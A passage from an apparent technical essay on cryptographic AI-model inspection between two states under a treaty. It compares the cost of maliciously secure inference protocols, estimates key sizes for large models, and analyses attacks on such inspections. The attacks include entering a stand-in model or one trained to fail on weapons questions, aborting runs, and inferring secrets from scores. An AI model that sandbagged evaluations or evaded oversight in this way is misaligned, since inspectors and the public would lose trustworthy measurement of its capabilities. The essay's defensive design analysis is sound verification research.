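In the preparation phase, MUSE took about 2.2 times as long as Delphi, and Overdrive took about 21 times as long as MUSE, so protection against both sides took about 46 times as long as semi-honest security. In the online phase, MUSE again took about 2.2 times as long as Delphi, and Overdrive took about 8.6 times as long as MUSE, for a combined factor of about 19. For the satellite calculation that Brandon and colleagues tested without an honest majority, the factor was about 130.

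Part of the gap arises because Delphi is specialised for neural networks, while Overdrive can compute any function. A specialised protocol that stayed secure even if either side cheated might be considerably faster than Overdrive.

Function secret sharing still requires someone to make the keys. If the two states make them together, neither may learn the mask, so they have to generate the keys through a secure computation. A key is a binary tree with one level for each bit of the hidden number, and each level takes a round of communication. With 61-bit numbers and 70 milliseconds per round, one batch of keys takes at least 4 seconds, which is bearable because the states can make many keys in parallel. Computing every level securely for all the keys that a large model needs is harder. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* mentions a recent design, VeriFSS,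 that generates keys with active security and no dealer, but gives no figures for its speed. The paper predicts that preparation without a dealer will still take far more time and communication than the online phase.

If A and B could finish an inspection in a day with a dealer they both trust, a 46-fold slowdown without one could stretch it to a month and a half.

### When only one side may cheat

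Protection against one malicious side now adds much less overhead than it used to, although sources disagree about how large the overhead was at first. Xu and colleagues put MUSE's computation and communication at at least 15 times Delphi's, and Fang and colleagues give a factor of about 15 for both. MUSE's developers measured a much smaller increase in time.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that MUSE's online phase is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than the equivalent semi-honest protocol and uses 1.4 times as much communication. According to their conference slides, the preparation phase has about 2.2 times the latency and 20 times the communication. The developers' factors of 15 and 20 are therefore plausible for total communication, since the parties exchange most of the data during preparation. A factor of 15 in time doesn't fit the measurements. On a slow connection, though, sending the data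 would take up most of the time, and the delay could also approach 20 times Delphi's.

MUSE needs little time and communication in its online phase because it checks the client's tagged shares during preparation and releases the keys for the garbled circuits only if the shares are valid.

According to Xu and colleagues, almost 99% of MUSE's communication comes from the non-linear layers, so later designers focused on those layers. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses 23 to 29 times less total communication than MUSE and runs up to 11.4 times faster. If MUSE sends about 20 times as much as Delphi, SIMC sends about as much as Delphi or slightly less. Chandran and colleagues also report that SIMC outperformed the best semi-honest system of the time.

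CRISP reduced the communication again. For a seven-layer image network, Fang and colleagues report these totals, including preparation:

| | SIMC | CRISP |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent | 6.3 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Time | 67 seconds | 39 seconds |

Running time fell much less than communication because most of it is spent on homomorphic encryption in the linear layers, which both systems use. The tests used a laptop processor and networks of two and seven layers, so they provide little evidence about language models.

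CRISP also saves some work by leaving out one of the two checks in the method it builds on. It keeps the check against altered shares but drops the one against selective failure. Fang and colleagues argue that machine learning doesn't need the dropped check, because the attack would test whether all the values are zero, which is very unlikely in a real network. That may be reasonable for a company that serves ordinary customers. Two states would probably want the check back, or at least a proof that the protocol is secure without it, because a hostile intelligence service has more time to look for a case that the argument missed.

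Protection against a malicious model owner takes no more time or communication. *VerifyML* reports using about a third of SIMC's computation and communication, and its non-linear layers send less data than Delphi's. Dong and colleagues ran ResNet50, a fairly large image network, over a long-distance connection in 8.7 minutes with 10.1 gibibytes of communication, which was slightly faster than the semi-honest protocol they used for comparison. Their system detects cheating by mixing in queries with known answers, so it needs little extra cryptography.

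So protection against one side can add almost no overhead, while protection against both sides without a dealer took about 46 times as long in the preparation phase of the MUSE benchmark. This is largely because a party assumed to follow the protocol can do the dealer's work, as the server does in MUSE. If the server may also cheat, no party can do that work alone.

### When one of three servers may cheat

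Adding a neutral third state would reduce the time and communication that malicious security requires, if at most one of the three states cheats. Cheng and colleagues report that Privformer, which is secure in this setting, takes about five times as long as the semi-honest Ditto on a basic transformer. Comparisons take up half of Privformer's time on a local network and more than 80% over long distances.

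Mosformer replaces these comparisons, which Privformer takes from the Falcon framework, with a method based on function secret sharing. Each comparison of 32-bit numbers takes 18 rounds and 760 bits of communication, about a quarter of what Falcon needs. Overall, Mosformer runs 3.4 to 5.3 times faster than Privformer and Falcon. Its online phase is also 1.2 to 9 times faster than those of several semi-honest systems, including BOLT, BumbleBee, PUMA and Ditto.

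This doesn't mean that malicious security adds no time or communication, because Mosformer uses newer techniques than its semi-honest competitors. For example, it switches to smaller numbers where a layer allows it, which reduces the running time by 30%. A semi-honest protocol could do the same. To measure how much the protection itself adds, one would have to compare Mosformer with a semi-honest version of Mosformer, just as the fairest comparison for VIGOR-DFA is with its semi-honest predecessor.

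The comparison also covers only the online phase. Beforehand, the three servers have to generate one-time keys for every comparison and table lookup, without a dealer, and verify that the keys are well formed. Cheng and colleagues do this time-consuming key generation in advance to keep it out of the online time. In SIGMA, making and sending keys took about nine tenths of the total time on a local network. If Mosformer's preparation took a similar share, its total time would be about ten times its online time, and it would lose its lead over semi-honest systems that need little preparation.

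For an inspection, the total time matters more than the online time. A chatbot company can prepare keys overnight so that its customers get quick answers, but A and B mainly need to know how long their computers and the cable between them will be busy.

### A thousand questions for a seven-billion-parameter model

Suppose B has written 1,000 questions of 128 tokens each for a model the size of LLaMA2-7B. According to *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, each question needs 256 GB of key material with semi-honest security and 563 GB with malicious security and a dealer. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so the transfers take several days:

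| | Semi-honest | Malicious, with a dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Keys for one question | 256 GB | 563 GB |
| Keys for 1,000 questions | 256 TB | 563 TB |
| Transfer at 10 gigabits per second | 2.4 days | 5.2 days |

On the paper's local network, the malicious protocol takes 661 seconds per question, including 563 seconds for the keys. The other 98 seconds add up to about 27 hours over 1,000 questions, compared with about 6 hours in the semi-honest case.

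Two governments could wait five days and could afford the data transfer and electricity. Sending 563 TB costs about $11,000 at the cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte that Huang and colleagues use. The processors would use a little over one kilowatt-hour of electricity for all 1,000 questions.

The states could also avoid sending the keys over the network. The keys don't depend on the questions or the weights, so the dealer could write them to about twenty large disks and deliver these before B has finished its questions. The disks would need guarding, because anybody who copied the masks and recorded the messages could recover the secrets. The disks would also have to be fast. Huang and colleagues calculate that reading keys for BERT-Base from disk at 1 gigabyte per second would reduce online throughput to 12% of its normal level. At around 10 gigabytes per second, the slowdown would practically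 disappear.

Malicious security is therefore practical for a test of this size if the states have a dealer. A semi-honest protocol would save them less than three days, and they would have much less reason to trust the score.

### Longer answers and larger models

The 128 tokens in these figures are the question. One pass through the model produces only one token of the answer, which is enough for a multiple-choice test. A longer answer takes another pass for each additional token.

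The malicious protocol uses about 4.4 GB of keys for each token it processes (563 ÷ 128). If the states store the intermediate results in shared form, as chatbots do with ordinary numbers, each new token needs at least another 4.4 GB. A thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each would then take about 5,000 TB of keys, and the transfer would grow from 5 days to 46, compared with about 21 days under semi-honest security. If the states didn't store the intermediate results, each pass would have to process the whole text again, and a single answer would need about 2,800 TB of keys, more than half of what all thousand answers need with storage.

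These estimates are on the low side. A transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token increases as the text gets longer. Huang and colleagues found that other layers still accounted for most of BERT-Base's communication for texts of up to 512 tokens, but as texts get longer, the comparisons between tokens eventually account for most of it. The states would also have to choose each next token inside the protocol, by comparing the scores of some 32,000 candidates.

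Long answers also make waiting time a problem again, because A and B can process many questions together but can't start on the second token of an answer before they have the first. Huang and colleagues' timings imply that SIGMA needs about 450 round trips for one pass through BERT-Base. At 70 milliseconds per round trip, 1,000 consecutive passes would involve almost 9 hours of waiting, and nearly twice as long with a maliciously secure protocol's additional checks. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers instead of 12, so its passes would take longer still.

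Reasoning models make the problem worse because they may write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. At 4.4 GB per token, 30,000 tokens need about 132 TB of keys. Sending these keys at 10 gigabits per second takes more than a day for one question and over three years for a thousand.

The most powerful models are also far larger than LLaMA2-7B. The keys grow more slowly than the model, since their size depends on the number of values that pass through non-linear layers rather than on the number of weights. LLaMA2-7B has 64 times as many parameters as BERT-Base but needs only 15 times as much key material. If the same pattern held up to a trillion parameters, the keys would grow by another factor of about 25. A thousand short questions would then require about 14,000 TB of keys, which would take four months to send at 10 gigabits per second. This estimate extrapolates from only two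 models of different designs, so the real figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

The time spent on linear layers grows in proportion to the number of weights. In the malicious setting, these layers take about 52 seconds per question for LLaMA2-7B. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would take about two hours per question on one GPU per side, and a thousand questions would take almost three months. With 100 GPUs per side, the states could finish in about a day if they divided the work efficiently. They could also lay a faster cable, which at 400 gigabits per second would cut four months of transfers to a little over three days.

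B could avoid most of this time and communication by asking only multiple-choice questions. These test fairly well what a model knows about, say, dangerous viruses, but they are a poor test of whether it can plan and carry out a long cyberattack, which may take thousands of steps and millions of tokens.

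## What can a state still do when the protocol is maliciously secure?

A maliciously secure protocol forces State A to compute the score correctly, but A still chooses which model to enter. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* lists ten ways a malicious computer could attack a private computation, and presents a design that stops eight of them. The other two are entering a false input, which the ideal functionality allows, and stopping the run, which the design can't prevent. The usual security proofs also don't cover the information that the score itself reveals, or the possibility that a neutral state helping with the computation may receive secrets it wasn't meant to see.

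### A correct score for the wrong model

*Input substitution* means entering a false input into a protocol that then runs correctly. In the running example, A's model scores 37, and the treaty restricts models that score above 25. A can no longer lower the score by changing its share, but it can keep the dangerous model on another computer and enter an older model that scores 17, or a copy of the dangerous one that it has trained to fail on questions about weapons. Every tag will be valid, and the score will be correct for the model A entered.

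This takes more effort than sending 60 instead of 80, because A needs a stand-in and can't choose its score exactly. But any score up to 25 works, and teaching a model to do badly in a few subjects takes far less work than training it in the first place.

Oddly, the freedom to choose an input also means that a maliciously secure protocol isn't always secure against semi-honest parties. Hazay and Lindell (2010) explain this in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*. An exercise from a University of Illinois course gives a small example. A holds a bit *x* and B holds a bit *y*. B should learn *x* AND *y*, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and A should learn nothing. In the protocol, A just sends *x* to B.

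When *y* is 0, the result is 0 whatever *x* is, so a semi-honest B should learn nothing about *x*. But B has just received *x*. A simulator that knows only *y* and the result would have to guess *x*, and would be wrong half the time if *x* were random. The protocol therefore isn't secure against semi-honest parties.

A malicious B, however, learns nothing extra from the message, because it could have entered *y* = 1 in the ideal arrangement and the trusted third party would have returned *x* AND 1, which is *x*. The protocol therefore counts as maliciously secure, even though A sends its secret in the clear.

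Hazay and Lindell call this a technicality and repair it by letting the semi-honest attacker change its input too. It still matters in practice to two states. If B honestly enters 0 and a thief later copies its records, the thief finds *x*, which B never asked for. Semi-honest security would have protected *x* from the thief, so the states should ask for a proof of both semi-honest and malicious security.

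### Holding A to one model

The usual first step against input substitution is a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) uses the example of an insurance company that could switch models after passing an audit. To prevent this, the company publishes a commitment to the audited model and proves in zero knowledge that each answer came from that model.

In that workflow, the company sees the audit data before it commits. A should instead have to commit before it sees B's questions, because otherwise it could train a stand-in on them and commit to the stand-in.

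A commitment proves only that state A enters the same model each time. If A commits to a stand-in model on the first day, it can use that model to pass every later inspection.

The protocol also has to check that the weights A enters match the commitment. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system for this kind of check, because parties may alter their inputs between using a model and auditing it. During training, Arc produces a short cryptographic receipt that links the model to its training data. When a customer uses the model, Arc extends the receipt to cover the question and the answer. The customer can demand an audit months later, and the owners of the data and model then have to enter versions that match the receipt. The paper reports that Arc's check is up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives tested.

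B could use such receipts if A sold access to its model. B's agents could buy answers as ordinary customers, keep the receipts and have the model that produced them inspected. This would work for a public chatbot but not for a model that only A's armed forces use.

### Who could vouch for the model?

A signature from a trusted source proves more than A's own commitment. Lycklama and colleagues explain that a regulator usually signs a commitment to the model in systems that let customers check whether a fair model produced their predictions. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* describes a similar option, in which the customer or an independent authority approves a commitment to the exact weights and the protected module rejects any others. The paper notes that publishing a hash of the architecture would not be enough, because a substitute model can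 have the same architecture and different weights.

But a regulator who signs a file received from A can confirm only that A later enters the same file, not that the file contains A's most capable model. To confirm that, the regulator would have to know where the weights came from, for example by watching the training run. If A let a foreign inspector watch closely enough, A might no longer need a cryptographic protocol to hide the model from B.

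### Proving that the model is good enough

Dong and colleagues write that maliciously secure protocols cannot force a server to use a high-quality model, so their design, *Fusion*, also has the customer test the model on public examples.

In *Conan*, the customer chooses the test set on which the owner proves the model's accuracy, and a later check ensures that the owner uses the same weights to answer the customer's queries. Chen and colleagues report that the accuracy proof took less than 75 seconds for each of two small image networks. It is needed only once per model, but the owner has to see the test examples to produce it, so B would have to use questions it didn't mind revealing.

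The treaty caps the model's ability, but an accuracy proof only shows that the model has at least a certain level of ability. That can still help B. Suppose A sells a chatbot that solves 90% of a set of university science problems. B could refuse to inspect any model that solves fewer than 85%, which would probably rule out the older model. It would not rule out the copy that A has trained to fail only on weapons questions. To catch that copy, B would have to show that it could do better than it does, which an accuracy proof cannot show.

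### Why cryptography can't find the other model

B mainly wants to know whether the model it inspected is the one A uses, and whether A has a more dangerous one. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a milder version of the problem, in which a bank must prove that its credit scores come from an approved model. The proof shows that the committed model produced a given score. Before issuing a certificate, the auditor still needs separate evidence about where the input data came from and whether the bank deployed the approved system unaltered.

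Stronger cryptography wouldn't remove this need. Suppose A owns only the committed model and sends B a series of messages during the inspection. A could send exactly the same messages if it also had a second model on a computer that took no part, so no calculation on what B sees could tell the two cases apart.

B therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from A, such as a network tap's record of what A's data centres send out. B could then check a random sample of the recorded answers against the committed model. This would link the model to the answers leaving those data centres, but it wouldn't cover computers that B doesn't know about.

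### Stopping the run

Suppose A does enter its real model. Under security with abort, A may still see the score of 37 first and stop the run before B gets it.

Cryptographers would prefer a *fair* protocol, in which either both states get the result or neither does. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) showed that two parties can't always have one. The proof concerns two parties tossing a coin by exchanging messages.

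At every point in the exchange, each party has a fallback answer, heads or tails, that it would give if the other went silent. The two answers are independent before the first message, so they match only by chance, but they should almost always match after the last. At least one message must therefore make a match more likely. A party that wants heads can check its own fallback answer when it reaches that message and decide whether to quit just before or just after sending it.

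If honest parties always end up agreeing, one party can shift the other's result by at least

0.5 ÷ (4*r* + 1)

where *r* is the number of rounds. With 100 rounds that is about 0.12 percentage points, so more rounds reduce the unfairness but never remove it. States could live with such a small bias in a coin toss. But the result also rules out a perfectly fair protocol for XOR, because two parties who could compute XOR fairly could each enter a random bit and use the answer as their coin. No general method can therefore make every two-party computation fair.

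For two decades, many cryptographers concluded that two parties could compute nothing interesting fairly. Gordon, Hazay and colleagues (2008), in *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, showed that this was wrong. One of their protocols lets the states find out whether A's number is greater than B's. If both numbers lie between 1 and 100, it works as follows:

1. The states prepare 100 rounds of sealed messages. A will learn the answer in the round that equals its own number, and B in the round that equals its number.
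2. They exchange the messages round by round.
3. If A quits before B has its answer, B pretends that A's number was the number of the current round, and works out the answer from that.

Suppose A's number is 30 and B's is 60. A learns in round 30 that its number is not greater than B's, and quits in round 40. B compares 40 with 60 and gets the same answer. The same holds for other numbers, because A can learn the answer before B only if A's number is no greater than B's. If A quits before round 30, it hasn't learned anything, and the effect is the same as if it had entered a smaller number.

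An inspection doesn't fit this protocol. The number of rounds grows with the number of possible inputs, and a model with seven billion 8-bit weights has 2 to the power of 56 billion possible values. The protocol also excludes functions that contain an XOR. An inspection could easily contain one, since a biology model might fail on biology questions and pass on chemistry questions, while a chemistry model might do the reverse. Gordon and colleagues found fair protocols for some functions that contain an XOR, so an XOR doesn't rule out a fair inspection, but states can't count on having one.

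### Could a treaty forbid it?

The states can arrange for B to get the score first. A then can't stop the protocol after seeing a bad score to keep it from B, although A has probably tested its own model and may stop anyway. B could withhold the score from A, but that seems less harmful, since the inspection is mainly for B's benefit.

Who sees the score first matters most if B writes new questions after every interrupted run. Suppose A's model would pass with 20% of the question sets that B might write. If A sees the score first and can stop and try again up to four times, its chance of passing at least once rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). A repeated run should therefore use the same committed model and questions.

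The treaty could also penalize a state for stopping the protocol. Lycklama and colleagues require *identifiable abort* for audits, which means that the honest parties learn who stopped the run. They argue that a cheater could otherwise block every audit without fear of the consequences. They consider security with abort sufficient for ordinary training and use of a model.

The simplest rule would count a stopped run as a failed inspection, so A would gain nothing by stopping after a bad score. But an inspection that runs on many computers for several days may also stop because of a power cut, a software bug or a broken cable. If this happens in 2% of honest runs, an honest state would have a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of failing at least one of 20 inspections under this rule.

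Letting the states repeat a failed run would be better. If faults are independent, an honest run fails three times in a row only about 8 times in a million, while a state that wants to hide its score has to stop every run. But a bug that stops the first run may well stop the next two, so the states should rehearse beforehand with a public model and public questions on the same machines.

Repeated runs can also leak information about B's questions. In a selective failure attack, A learns something from whether the run stops, so each extra run may give A another bit. The states would need to limit the number of attempts, and perhaps use new questions once they reached the limit.

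A penalty for A also gives B a reason to cause failures. B could send an invalid tag or disconnect a cable and blame A, and other governments couldn't tell which state was at fault. If both states signed and encrypted their messages and sent them through a neutral mailbox, the mailbox could show which state had stopped sending messages. The mailbox would have to be reliable, but it wouldn't need to read the messages. Without further proof, it would still be hard to tell which state was responsible for an invalid tag inside an encrypted message.

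A neutral helper can do more when several parties are computing. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which a helper who follows the rules can open a cheating party's shares to the others, who then finish the computation without that party. But this works only if at least two of the computing parties are honest. If A and B were the only parties and the helper opened A's shares, B could combine them with its own and read A's weights. The protocol therefore falls back to security with abort when there are only two parties, which is the case that matters here.

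### What the score gives away

A secure protocol hides everything except the agreed output, so it can't hide what the states can work out from that output. Chen and colleagues write that attacks that reconstruct a model from its answers are outside the scope of all secure inference protocols of this type, whether or not the customer cheats.

Suppose B enters 100 questions and the score is the number that A's model answers correctly. The score is 37 in one inspection. In the next, B replaces one question with one that no model could answer, and the score falls to 36. B then knows that the model could answer the question it removed. If the states repeat this often enough, B gets a separate result for every question, even though the protocol reveals only the total each time.

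B can also enter 100 versions of the same question, so that the score shows how the model answers it. If A has trained its model on military documents, B could ask whether a certain base holds nuclear weapons.

A can learn about B's questions in a similar way. If A entered a model that knows only chemistry and it scored 12, A could infer that about 12 of the questions are about chemistry. Making A commit to one model for all inspections would largely prevent this. B could also withhold the score from A until B has retired the questions.

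Limits on the output protect the weights well. At 6.7 bits per score, monthly inspections would reveal at most about 800 bits, or 100 bytes, in ten years. If B received full answers instead, a thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each could carry up to 15 million bits, assuming a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. That is still a small fraction of the 56 billion bits in a model with seven billion 8-bit weights, but the answers could contain whole documents that the model has memorised, or help B train a model of its own.

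A limit on the number of bits doesn't protect a secret that fits into one bit, such as whether a particular base holds nuclear weapons. To protect such a secret, the states also have to restrict the questions. The agreed function could reject near-duplicate questions, and an auditor could check a sample for questions unrelated to the treaty. Arc does something similar by accepting audit requests only for predictions that the system has made.

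These limits also reduce what B can find out. B can't tell from a one-bit pass or fail whether A's model came close to the threshold or whether its score has doubled since the last inspection. Inspectors who want to understand a dangerous ability usually need to read the model's answers, and A would have to decide how many it could safely show them.

### Secrets that reach a neutral state

A and B could get an honest majority by inviting a neutral state, C. However, *MPC with Friends and Foes* (Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky, 2020) points out that the usual definition of malicious security restricts what the attacker learns but not what honest parties learn about one another.

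Many honest-majority protocols split each secret into three shares, any two of which reveal it. Suppose one of A's weights is 37. The protocol adds a random number, say 10, once for A's share, twice for B's and three times for C's, so the shares are 47, 57 and 67. A single share reveals nothing, because the random number could be anything. But if B sends its 57 to C, C can subtract it from 67 to get the random number, 10, and then subtract 10 twice from 57 to get 37.

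B has broken the rules, but C has followed every instruction and received a message. If B does this for every weight, C ends up with A's model. The usual proof still holds, because B, the only attacker, has learned nothing it shouldn't know. But after the inspection, C may sell the model, use it or give it to B in return for a favour. Spies could also steal it from C.

C could promise to delete any message it hadn't asked for. Alon and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, since reliable deletion is hard and an attacker can hide extra information in messages that the protocol requires. Choosing a protocol that tolerates more malicious parties doesn't always help either. Alon and colleagues found that some such protocols still let a smaller number of malicious parties leak secrets to an honest one.

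They therefore propose a stricter definition. It requires a simulator for the attackers' view, as usual, and another for the view of a group of honest parties, even if the attackers send that group everything they have. If *t* parties are malicious, up to *h* honest ones may pool what they see, and there are *m* parties in total, a protocol can guarantee everyone the result for every function only if

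2*t* + *h* < *m*

With A, B and C, one cheat and one curious helper, the left side and *m* are both 3, so the condition fails. Adding a second neutral state would raise *m* to 4 and satisfy it. If A might also recruit one of the neutral states, *t* would be 2, and the inspection would need six states.

The proof of this limit describes an attack that works for some functions. A malicious party can follow the protocol up to a certain round, quit, and send its records to one of the other two, who then has a much better chance of working out the result than the remaining party does. In an inspection, this could leave C knowing A's score while B does not.

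If the three states accept that a cheat may stop the run, they could also use the 1987 protocol of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson. Alon and colleagues show that it meets a version of the stricter definition with identifiable abort. But that protocol doesn't need an honest majority, and the states would mainly have invited C to avoid the heavy cryptography that such protocols require.

Even a trusted dealer that leaves before the inspection can receive secrets in this way. If the dealer kept its records and B sends it the masked numbers from the run, the dealer can remove the masks and read A's secrets. Both states would therefore want proof that the dealer had destroyed its records before they entered their inputs, or a dealer with no use for a frontier model and no way to sell one.
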